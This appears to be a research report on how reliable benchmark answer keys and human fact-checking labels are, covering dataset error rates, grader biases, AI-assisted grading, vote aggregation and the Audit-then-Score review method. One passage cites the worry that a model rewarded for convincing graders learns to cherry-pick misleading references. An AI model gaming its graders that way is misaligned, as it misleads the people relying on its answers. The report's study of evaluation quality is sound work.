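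The gains of about 8 to 12 points may overstate how much the original key had lowered the models' scores. The reviewers used AI answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions, so the new key could favour answers that models tend to give. One repair is debatable for this reason. It involves speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share is accepted if the same model plays both parts as a sanity check. The original answer was less than 1, because the two runs use slightly different arithmetic on the chip. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the check could defend the original.

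Alibaba also makes Qwen3-Max, one of the models tested, but that model's score rose no more than most of the others, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same, except that Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 were tied before the repairs. The faulty key therefore had little effect on comparisons between these models, but the original scores understated their expert knowledge.

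Zhai and colleagues also report that, among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage, 38% of the answers were wrong. This figure doesn't confirm FutureHouse's 29%, because it leaves out every biology question that had already passed, and the rate for the whole subject must therefore be lower.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin, Hilton and Evans published it in 2021 and wrote the questions and reference answers themselves. They then asked two outside researchers to try random samples, and estimated that an independent reader might disagree with 2% to 6% of the reference answers. This was a reasonable first check, but it involved only two people. A full re-check by outsiders is hard to find, although the benchmark is now five years old and some answers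 may be out of date.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions that should each have one indisputable answer. Two people answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which they agreed. A third person then answered a random 1,000 and matched the key on 94.4%. OpenAI examined the other 5.6% and attributed half to mistakes by the third person or the automatic grader, and half to real problems such as ambiguous questions or contradictory websites. It therefore estimates that the dataset has an error rate of about 3%.

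The third person answered a random sample, so this estimate doesn't depend on what an AI model disputes. It can still miss an error that all three people copied from the same website.

Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified in 2025, a selection of 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA. They criticized the original for wrong labels, repeated questions and too many questions on a few topics, and they reconciled sources that disagreed. They removed many of the other 3,326 questions because they duplicated another question or made the mix of topics uneven, so the number removed doesn't measure the error rate.

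### The rates side by side

The rates below measure different things. Rates from random samples can describe a whole dataset. Rates based on labels that an AI disputed are minimums, and rates from one subject or one label apply only to that subject or label.

| Dataset | Share in question | Who re-checked | How they chose the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 claim datasets combined | 6.7% wrong, 9.1% ambiguous | Five of the paper's authors | Labels disputed by AI models, in a filtered and balanced sample |
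| BEGIN, MNBM, VitaminC, PAWS | 21.2%, 16.9%, 8.1%, 6.2% wrong | Two of the paper's authors | Labels disputed by AI models, in random samples of 160 |
| DeFacto, "consistent" summaries only | 26% with an unsupported detail | The paper's authors, with AI suggestions | Random sample of 500 |
| AmbiFC | 3.2% of reviewed tasks wrong | The dataset's authors | Daily samples, with more from careless graders |
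| MMLU | 6.49% faulty, including unclear questions | 14 experts | 100 random questions per subject, weighted by subject size |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | About 29% contradicted by research | FutureHouse, with outside experts | Text-only questions in those subjects |
| Humanity's Last Exam, public set | 15.4% disputed by experts | The exam's organisers | Their own review of the public questions |
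| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain | Alibaba, with outside experts | All 2,500 questions |
| TruthfulQA | 2% to 6% open to disagreement | Two outside researchers | Random samples |
| SimpleQA | About 3% faulty | A third person, then OpenAI | Mismatches in a random sample of 1,000 |

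## Why graders misjudge claims, and what sources and evidence change

Graders make more mistakes when they hurry, judge claims outside their field, find nothing in a search or hand the work to a chatbot, and when an answer sounds confident. Requiring them to quote a passage for every verdict prevents some of these mistakes and exposes others, but the passage may be wrong or out of date. In a series of experiments at Google DeepMind, an AI assistant that found evidence helped inexperienced graders. When it also gave its reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

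### Too little time

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers £0.60 to check two chatbot answers for seven kinds of fault, including factual errors. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2.8 minutes. In that time a worker had to read both answers, look up any facts on Google or Wikipedia and score each answer's overall quality. The workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of a smaller set they checked carefully. Haste may explain part of the gap, but the researchers may also have been stricter than the workers.

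Paying people to be careful may help a little. In the DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues found that the bonus slowed graders down but barely changed their overall accuracy. On the difficult sentences that the AI judge got wrong, it raised unassisted graders' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

Extra time doesn't help graders who use it badly. In the study, the group that saw a list of search results with each sentence took longer than any other group but was hardly more accurate than people with no help.

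Graders who rush should miss more false details, especially in claims with several parts, where the false detail may come last. Comparing a grader's quick labels with their slow ones can mislead, because difficult claims take everyone longer. A better test is to compare graders on the same hidden check item and see whether the quicker ones get it wrong more often.

### Claims outside the grader's field

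Someone new to a subject may not know which words to search for, or which of two conflicting sources specialists trust. They may also fail to see that two statements mean the same thing, as with the equivalent logic formulas that MMLU's answer key treats as different.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) write in *WebGPT* that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They believed their system invented fewer facts than GPT-3, the model it was built on, but they did not test this directly, because the people labelling its answers found subtle inventions hard to spot.

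Comparing a grader's results across subjects helps distinguish missing knowledge from carelessness. A grader who does well on check items about sport but badly on those about medicine probably lacks medical knowledge, while one who does badly on everything is more likely careless. A project can make this comparison only if it records the subject of every check item and has enough items in each subject.

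Graders also need to be able to skip a claim. Jain and colleagues let people skip sentences but asked them to avoid it, which is understandable when every sentence needs several labels, but may lead people to guess. Sending the claim to a specialist is usually better, although the PhD-level specialists who checked research reports still missed at least 28% of the planted errors.

### Confident wording

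Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an answer's tone affects how people check it. They instructed five chatbots to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it well. Crowd workers checked the answers without seeing those instructions, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The figures below exclude answers in which the chatbot refused to help.

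| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Most the workers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that every error the workers reported was real and that the researchers' subset was typical. The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

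Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the assertive answers may not have contained twice as many errors as the cautious ones, which were shorter and made fewer claims. But even if both styles contained errors equally often, the workers should have reported about as many in each, and they reported less than a third as many in the assertive answers.

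Difficult vocabulary had no such effect. The workers reported errors in 4.4% of answers full of technical terms and 5.1% of answers in simple language. These percentages are out of date, because the chatbots were from 2023 and made many more mistakes than current ones. But people probably still trust a confident tone.

An answer that looks bad can have the opposite effect, leading graders to report errors that aren't there. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer a chatbot had written for a different question. Workers marked it down for relevance, as they should have, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though their instructions told them to judge the facts separately.

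A project can test for this bias with pairs of check items that make the same false claim, one in a firm tone and one in a cautious tone. Each grader should see only one version of a pair, chosen at random. If graders catch the cautious version more often, tone is affecting their labels. Splitting answers into short claims before grading removes much of the tone. But the short claims should keep words like "may", because "this drug may cause headaches" and "this drug causes headaches" are different claims.

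### Searches that find nothing

When the fact-checker in the Arbore case missed the page with the evidence, the only label that fitted was "not supported", so the failed search counted against the chatbot.

With a different grading form, the same failed search can let a false claim pass. Hosking and colleagues asked workers to say, yes or no, whether an answer contained a factual error. A worker who found no evidence about a false claim would probably have said no. Whether failed searches raise or lower a score depends largely on which label graders use when they have no evidence.

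Graders can substantially inflate the reported error rate if they mark claims false when they can't find evidence for them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and graders catch 80 of the 100 false ones. They also fail to find evidence for 5% of the true claims and mark those 45 false. The reported error rate is then 12.5% when the real one is 10%, and 36% of the 125 claims marked false are true.

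It is hard to say how often this happens, because projects often merge the labels that would show it, as Jain and colleagues did. A "false" label given without a passage that contradicts the claim is a sign of it. Such labels will tend to be more common for claims about obscure people and minor details, where a true claim is hardest to confirm.

### Graders who ask a chatbot

Some graders may paste the claim into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Most of the evidence on this comes from other kinds of online work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used a chatbot for a text-summarising task.

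The share of workers who use chatbots now seems to depend heavily on where a project recruits them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific of using a chatbot, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. A chatbot is less useful for choosing "true" or "false" than for writing a survey answer, but graders might still use one to avoid the research behind the choice.

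Researchers often do little about AI-written answers from crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-written ones. Only 5 of the 44 had used detection software, and 6 kept the AI-written answers without treating them any differently.

Simple countermeasures have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number they suspected of using it fell from 4 in 50 to none in 50, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.

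#### Why the usual signs fail, and a better one

The clearest sign of chatbot use in those surveys was copying the survey's text and pasting in at least ten words from elsewhere. But honest fact-checking graders do this routinely, because they copy claims into a search engine and paste back the passages they find. Speed is no better a sign. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about 10 minutes on the survey, compared with 6 for everyone else, though that difference could be chance.

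Graders who follow the same chatbot will agree with it and with one another, so an unexplained jump in agreement is a reason to look more closely. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that giving several people the same AI suggestions automatically raises their agreement and makes AI models look more accurate when researchers score them against the resulting labels.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise test. The researchers have a popular chatbot label the same claims. They then check whether, among claims the chatbot gave the same label, two graders still agree more often than they would by chance.

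Suppose the chatbot labels 100 claims true, but 10 are false. Two honest graders each catch 80% of false claims and raise false alarms on 10% of true ones. They will agree on about 81% of the claims. One grader's label on one claim will match the other's label on a different claim about 72% of the time, because both graders mostly answer "true". The nine-point difference shows that the graders have information beyond the chatbot's labels. If one of them had copied the chatbot and answered "true" every time, both rates would be 83%.

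With 100 claims, chance can easily hide a nine-point difference, so the test needs a long record for each grader. Zhang and colleagues tried it on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters, not on fact-checking. It should catch people who copy some or all of their labels, but it is less reliable against someone who forms an opinion first and then decides when to follow the chatbot.

Copying a chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily make the labels less accurate. The AI judge in the DeepMind study was right more often than the crowd workers. But the labels would no longer be an independent check, and a chatbot may well accept a mistake that it or a similar model made. Hidden check items will expose copying only if the chatbot gets them wrong, so it makes sense to try candidate items on popular chatbots first and include some they get wrong.

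### A passage and a link for every verdict

Requiring graders to paste in the passage they based each verdict on, with a link to the page, guards against several of these problems. The practice grew out of systems in which the AI had to supply the passages.

WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 system, searched the web with Bing, saved extracts, and cited them in its answers. Graders could judge whether the extracts supported an answer without having to research the subject. Nakano and colleagues argued that this makes labels more accurate and consistent, because it is easier to write clear rules for judging support than for judging truth.

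DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Software restricted the model to quoting words that appeared in its source. Graders judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. Asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave an exact date and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date. A grader could see at once that the quotation did not support the answer.

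A project that makes graders supply the passages can check those passages in a similar way. When Jain and colleagues hired people to write sample fact-checks for training their AI judge, the form rejected any quotation that did not match the search result word for word and any explanation that cited no evidence. These checks stop a grader from submitting a verdict with no source or with a quotation that a chatbot made up. They don't show whether the passage supports the verdict, but a second person can usually judge that far faster than they could repeat the search.

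#### Evidence for "false" as well as "true"

Many graders will naturally quote a source when they accept a claim. Requiring a quote matters more when they reject one, because it separates claims that a source contradicts from claims for which the grader found no evidence. The fact-checker in the Arbore case would have needed a passage showing that he did not work for the newspaper, and would not have found one.

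Some false claims have no passage that contradicts them. If a chatbot invents a scientific paper, for example, no website will say that the paper does not exist. A grader can then check a source that should be complete, such as the journal's table of contents for that issue.

#### "Could not determine"

Graders who find no evidence for or against a claim need a label that counts as neither true nor false. Anyone publishing a score should report the share of these claims separately, since a model that makes many uncheckable claims has a different problem from one that makes many false ones.

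Lazy graders can also choose "could not determine" to avoid doing the research. Requiring them to list the searches they tried and the pages they opened makes this less tempting. Check items also help, because each has an answer that a careful person can find. A grader who often chooses "could not determine" on those items is giving up too soon.

#### What a passage cannot catch

A genuine quotation can support a false claim. Menick and colleagues had graders judge GopherCite's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Graders who saw the quotations rated 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. In a separate test, graders saw the benchmark's reference answers instead of the quotations and rated only 22.4% of the same answers true. Therefore, at least 36.9% of the answers were rated plausible and supported but were not true by the benchmark's standard.

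Some of the quotations came from satire or fiction, or used a metaphor that the answer took literally. The graders' comments suggest that they often noticed this, but the instructions had not prepared them for such cases. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to mislead, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions.

Nakano and colleagues worried that a model rewarded for convincing graders would learn to cherry-pick the most convincing references, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Graders who choose their own passages can also cherry-pick, by stopping at the first page that confirms their hunch. Asking them to search for evidence both for and against the claim should help, although it takes longer.

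### When the official text is wrong

A grader can also quote the right document accurately and still be wrong if the document has since been corrected. Gracia (2026) collected cases from European Union law, internet standards and science in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*.

| Source | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2002/15/EC, French version | Keep records for at least one year | Keep them for at least two years |
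| Directive 2014/95/EU, Italian version | An average of 500 employees | An average of more than 500 |
| RFC 1534, an internet standard | The message type is option 51 | It is option 53 |

Suppose a chatbot tells a French employer to keep the records for at least two years. A grader opens the directive as first published, finds "at least one year" and labels the claim false. The label passes every check described so far, because the grader has supplied an exact quotation and a link to an official source, but it is a false alarm. If the chatbot had answered "one year", the grader would have used the same page to label the claim true, which would have been a miss.

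Finding the same text on a second website may not help a grader, because both sites may have copied the same mistake. Gracia found at least 124 errors in EU law that had been corrected but were still circulating in a large collection of web pages, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's own. Gracia also found 60 such errors in internet standards, and the corrected wording appeared in a recent enough page for only 2 of them.

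Retracted research can mislead graders in a similar way. Of 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. A grader who relies on one of these newer papers might never learn that the original was retracted.

These cases are probably a small share of what graders see. The study found that 95.5% of the EU corrections it could test were missing from a legal dataset used to train AI. This figure covers only passages already known to contain an error, so it doesn't measure how much of EU law is wrong. In a random sample of 100 of the missing corrections, 46 were serious, or 20 under a stricter definition. An AI model judged how serious they were, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. But a law student checked the legal examples, and anyone can compare the published and corrected texts.

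The study tested five AI models, not human graders. Each model saw the original and corrected passages side by side and had to choose the one that applies. Without labels, the models chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. People would probably find the labelled version easy too. The results suggest that graders should record the date and version of any law, standard or paper they quote, and look for a correction or retraction before they decide.

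### What happens when an AI helps the grader

Graders spend much of their time finding evidence, which an AI can do quickly. Jain and colleagues tested how much of an AI judge's work graders should see. Their judge was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was unsure, meaning that no more than 62% of its repeated attempts gave the same verdict. The majority label from crowd workers without help was right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences.

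The researchers then split new sessions among ten separate groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the judge's work. The table shows individual graders' average accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

| What graders saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI judge was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
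| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper's main chart shows 69.3% accuracy for the group without help, but its appendix shows 67.3%. The lower figure fits the breakdown in the table, so quoted evidence probably raised accuracy by about six points rather than four.

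Graders who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The paper does not report the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in that row. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. On easier material, where the AI was usually right, the same kind of help could look clearly successful even while graders accepted most of its mistakes.

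Of the nine forms of help tested, only quoted evidence improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. That result is fairly weak, because with nine forms there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would do this well by luck. The harm from showing the reasoning and verdicts is much harder to attribute to chance. Neither on-screen warnings that the AI could be wrong nor a bonus for accuracy prevented it.

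#### Sending people only the difficult sentences

The researchers also combined the two kinds of grader, keeping the AI's label wherever it was confident and using the majority label from people on the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total.

| Who graded the 280 difficult sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI judge | 87.7% |
| Crowd workers without help | 89.3% |
| Crowd workers with search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |
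| Practised workers without help | 90.3% |
| Practised workers with search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised workers who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The best result is 91.3%, but comparing it with 89.3% isn't quite fair. People who had taken part before could join the session with quoted evidence, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make the combined method look better than it is. The combined method also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs, so the basic finding does not depend on that choice.

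Most of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no person graded. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 labels were still wrong, and the published figures imply that the AI was confident in about 125 of them. A project that routes claims this way should also have people grade a random sample of the confident labels.

#### Why practice changed the result

In the last wave, the graders had more experience, and quoted evidence no longer made a clear difference. On the 280 difficult sentences, graders without help were right 74.1% of the time. Those who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

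Experienced graders may already have known how to find the evidence, in which case the AI would have added little besides errors. Some may also have remembered sentences from earlier sessions, since the researchers used the same set throughout. A project therefore can't assume that AI help that works for new graders will keep working. It can check by occasionally giving graders some claims without AI help and comparing their accuracy on hidden items with and without it.

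The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old. A better judge would make fewer mistakes for people to copy, but people would also have fewer chances to improve on its labels.

### Specimen instructions for graders

These instructions are for people who search the web themselves. Project teams would change the date and the expected time to suit their claims.

1. Decide whether the claim was true on 1 December 2026. Ignore how confident or well written it sounds, and whether it answers the user's question. Pay attention to words such as "may", "about" and "first", which change what it means.
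2. Take the time you need. Most claims take 5 to 15 minutes, and we pay by the hour.
3. If you don't know enough about the subject to understand the claim or its sources, choose "pass to a specialist".
4. Look for evidence against the claim as well as for it. If a person's own page doesn't mention a job, try the employer's page.
5. Choose "true" only if you can paste in evidence for every part of the claim.
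6. Choose "false" only if you can paste in a passage that contradicts some part of it. A missing entry counts only if the source is meant to be a complete list.
7. Otherwise choose "could not determine", and list the searches you tried and the pages you opened.
8. Give the link and date for each passage. Make sure it isn't satire or fiction. For a law, technical standard or research paper, look for a newer version, a correction or a retraction.
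9. Don't ask a chatbot for the verdict or rely on an AI summary at the top of a search page. If you have done so, tell us. We will still pay you, and someone else will grade the claim.
10. We already know the answers to some of the claims and use them to measure how accurate the grading is.

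## Settling disagreements between graders

When graders disagree about a claim, the simplest way to choose its label is to vote. Voting corrects careless mistakes well, but it keeps any mistake that most graders make. A senior adjudicator or a discussion can lead to the correct label even when only a minority chose it, though each dispute then takes longer. Labels can also stay open to challenge after publication. In one test, specialists' accuracy on hidden check items rose from 61% to 91% over three rounds of reviewing an AI's objections. The labels clearly became more accurate for false claims, but it is unclear whether they did for true ones.

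### What each method costs

Suppose a project has 1,000 claims to label true or false. Each label takes 10 minutes, and any two graders disagree on 20% of claims. An adjudicator needs 20 minutes per dispute, and a discussion takes two people 15 minutes each.

| Method | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | Three labels per claim | 500 |
| Third grader for disputes only | Two labels per claim, and a third for 200 of them | 367 |
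| Votes weighted by past accuracy | Three labels per claim, plus 100 check items for each of ten graders | 667 |
| Senior adjudicator | Two labels per claim, and 200 disputes to settle | 400 |
| Discussion to consensus | Two labels per claim, and 200 discussions | 433 |
| Labels open to challenge | One label per claim, then reviews of an AI's objections | About 255 |

The first two methods produce identical labels, because a third grader can't change the majority once the first two agree. The last figure is based on the assumption that the later reviews take about half as long as the first labelling, as they did for Huang and colleagues. It excludes the cost of the AI, which was about $1.16 per claim for the checker they built.

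### What a vote can and can't correct

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build datasets, calls majority voting a strong baseline that more complex methods often struggle to beat. But a vote only works well if graders make different mistakes. If five graders are each right with probability $p = 0.751$ and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

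$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2 \approx 0.90$$

The DeepMind crowd workers had that accuracy and averaged 5.5 labels per sentence, but their majority label was right only 80.6% of the time.

Ties may explain part of the gap. Jain and colleagues counted a tie as "inaccurate", which is a false alarm when the sentence is true. Six independent graders with this accuracy would tie on about 13% of sentences. If half the sentences had six labels and nearly all were true, the tie rule would account for about three of the nine missing points. Using an odd number of graders prevents ties.

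Uneven difficulty probably explains more. The invented figures below come close to the real result.

| Sentences | One grader | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (80% of the total) | 87.5% right | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Hard (20%) | 25% right | 10% | Nearly 0% |
| All | 75% | 81% | 80% |

Most graders get the hard sentences wrong, so taking a majority vote makes those labels less accurate. Voting does improve the labels on easy sentences, but five graders already get nearly all of those right, so increasing the number to 101 adds almost nothing.

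*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) found both kinds of mistake when crowd workers judged statements about COVID-19. In the later batches, most of the errors came from people who answered at random, and a vote can correct many of those. The other errors seemed to depend on the statement. Some statements were too vague to search for, some had little official data behind them, and some concerned stories that newer news had made hard to find. Anyone searching for evidence on these statements would have the same difficulty.

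#### When the minority is right

Voting does the most harm when false claims are hard to spot. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Of 1,741 sections that contained claims, the graders unanimously found an error in only 6 and disagreed about another 402. Adjudicators then reviewed those disagreements, along with several hundred possible errors that only an AI judge had reported. Individual graders had caught only about a fifth of the errors the adjudicators confirmed.

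If five graders work independently and each has a 20% chance of catching a false claim, at least one will catch it 67% of the time, but a majority will catch it only 6% of the time. To avoid misses, a project should therefore send a claim to an adjudicator if even one grader gives evidence that it is false.

#### Weighted votes

A project can give more weight to graders who have done well on hidden check items. If graders' mistakes are independent, false alarms and misses are equally likely, and true and false claims are equally common, the best weight for a grader with accuracy $p$ is

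$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, exactly twice that of a grader who is right 75% of the time. If two of the weaker graders vote against the stronger one, the result is a tie.

The weights are only as reliable as the accuracy estimates. A grader who scores 90% on 50 check items could deserve a weight anywhere between 1.3 and 3.2. When the estimates are this imprecise, it is safer to weight graders equally and remove those who do very badly.

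A majority vote ignores how far apart ratings are, so graders who use a scale, such as false, half true and true, need a different rule. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that the mean of crowd workers' ratings matched expert ratings best, followed by the median and then the majority vote.

### Adjudicators and discussions

An adjudicator should be free to reject every grader's answer. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about cancer patients' records, the adjudicator saw both graders' answers side by side, with their evidence and comments, and could choose either one, give a third or decline to answer. If only one grader had answered, the adjudicator checked that answer instead of just accepting it. The researchers excluded any question that the adjudicator couldn't answer.

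But a second adjudicator might have decided differently. When Cecil and Freedman gave some sections to two adjudicators, medical experts disagreed with each other on 22 of 114 sections (19%), and fact-checkers on 66 of 203 (33%). Most of these sections were already in dispute, so adjudicators would probably agree more often on ordinary claims. Even so, a project should have a second person settle a sample of the disputes to find out how much the final labels depend on who decides.

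Adjudicators can also be swayed by a well-written but wrong comment. The medical experts upheld 87% of the errors that graders had reported, while the fact-checkers, who had to look for outside evidence, upheld 75%. The graders' comments may have influenced the medical experts more, though the experts may also have known things that the fact-checkers couldn't find. To limit this influence, adjudicators can record their own verdict first, then read both sides' evidence without knowing who wrote it.

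Discussion works best when one grader has missed something. In the Arbore case, a colleague who had found the newspaper's Wikipedia page could have settled the matter in a minute. Discussion works less well when one grader seems to be the authority. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that graders whose field differed even slightly from the topic often deferred to the main specialist, which can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Projects should keep the labels from before each discussion, because labels given afterwards are no longer independent.

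### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues doubted that adjudication by several experts would work for long research reports, because so few people know each topic well enough. Their alternative, Audit-then-Score, uses AI systems to find labels that may need correcting.

1. A specialist labels every claim. These labels and the reasons for them form the first version of the dataset.
2. An AI checker labels the same claims.
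3. Wherever it disagrees with the dataset, it must submit its own verdict with evidence and reasoning.
4. An auditor, who can be a specialist or a trusted AI, compares the two explanations and accepts the change if the AI's is better supported.
5. The accepted changes go into a new version of the dataset.
6. Only then does the AI checker receive a score, which compares its original verdicts with the new labels.

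The specialists who had labelled the claims were also the auditors. They knew that both they and the AI could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each AI was.

| Round | AI checker | Accuracy on hidden items | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
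| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Each audit took less time than the one before, partly because there were fewer disputes and partly because the specialists already knew the reports. A project on a tight budget could audit only some of the disputes. When the researchers replayed the recorded decisions with a random half of the disputes left out of each round, accuracy still reached 85.3% by the end.

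#### How often the AI helped or misled the specialists

The published breakdown of the auditors' decisions matches the results of the first audit.

| What happened | Hidden items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist was wrong and accepted the AI's correction | 32 | 22.4% |
| Specialist was wrong and rejected the AI's correction | 8 | 5.6% |
| Specialist was right and resisted the AI's mistake | 19 | 13.3% |
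| Specialist was right and the AI misled them | 4 | 2.8% |
| Both were right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Both were wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The AI was right on 73% of these items and the specialists on 61%. After the audit, the labels were right on 80%, so the specialists did more than copy the AI. They accepted 80% of its correct objections and 17% of its mistaken ones.

The specialist and the AI had both made 16 of the 28 remaining mistakes. Auditors who review only disputes can't find those. A later, stronger AI may dispute some of them, which is a good reason to run more than one round.

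### How much the 91% shows

The last version of the dataset had 13 wrong labels among the 143 hidden items. Since 120 of those items were false, the miss rate was at most 11%, down from at least 28%. Only 23 items were true, so the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 57%.

The cause of the gain is harder to identify. The same specialists returned to the same claims in every round, so some of the gain could have come from extra time to think. The AI checkers also became stronger each round. A second group of specialists who reviewed their own labels without an AI would have helped separate these effects. The first audit is the best evidence for the procedure itself, because its combined labels were better than the specialists' or the AI's alone.

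#### Labels that drift towards the AI

Labels change only when an AI objects to them, so they may come to match that AI's answers, including its mistakes. Suppose two AI checkers and the original labels are each right on 90% of 1,000 claims, with independent mistakes. One checker submits objections, and auditors accept them at the rates from the first audit. The labels improve from 90% right to about 96%. But against the revised labels, the checker that objected scores 91%, while the other checker scores 87% despite being equally accurate.

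In medical testing, the FDA warns against letting the reference standard depend partly on a new test's results, because the standard will then probably be biased in that test's favour.

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, the AI checker that supplied the objections in the last two audits. When they then compared AI checkers on the final labels, it came first with 83.4%, while the best competitor using the same underlying model scored 69.1%. An advantage of about four points from supplying the objections wouldn't explain a 14-point lead, but it could easily change the result of a closer comparison. Such comparisons would be fairer if every checker could object before any of them was scored.

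#### The safeguards

For future updates, Huang and colleagues plan to rely mainly on AI auditors, with several safeguards:

- They will keep testing the labels on hidden items.
- They will start an audit only if a new checker does better on those items than the current labels do.
- Experts will recheck the labels once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of them.
- Every published score will name the version of the dataset, and a log will list the changes.

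These rules are sensible, but the hidden set has so few true items that it is a weak defence against an AI that is too quick to call claims unsupported. Including a random sample of undisputed labels in each expert recheck would help. About a month after the audits, the specialists rechecked all the ordinary claims and gave the same label 92.7% of the time. This shows that they were consistent, but the recheck was not independent, because they were the same people and could see the AI verdicts.

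The researchers also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if a specialist and an AI auditor both accepted the objection. Accuracy rose from about 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. These differences, a gain of about three items and a loss of one, are too small to show which rule is better.

### One dispute from first label to final record

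SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, labels as true the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer. DeepFact-Eval rated it false, and Huang and colleagues had an expert review the disagreement. An adjudicator could settle it as follows.

The first step is to read exactly what the claim says. It is about the whole gene, with no mention of particular variants.

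The evidence for the original label is an abstract describing a Swedish study of 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without it. The researchers found no convincing link between cancer and the common variants of the gene. However, a rare mutation appeared in 0.7% of the women with cancer and 0.4% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.26 (95% interval 0.99 to 5.15). This result doesn't prove a link, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

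The AI's objection was that clinical geneticists treat *CHEK2* as a gene that moderately raises the risk of breast cancer, and that the same rare mutation is one of the harmful variants. The adjudicator should open a source for this and not rely on the AI's summary. If the source agrees, the claim is false, which is also what the expert decided. The final record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
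|---|---|
| Claim | *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer |
| Standard | True or false on the best evidence available on 1 December 2026 |
| First label | True, citing the Swedish study |
| Objection | False, citing clinical genetics sources on rare variants |
| Decision | False |
| Reason | The study supports a narrower claim, about common variants only |
| Decided by | Adjudicator 4, who had not labelled the claim before |
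| Version | Changed from "true" in version 2 |

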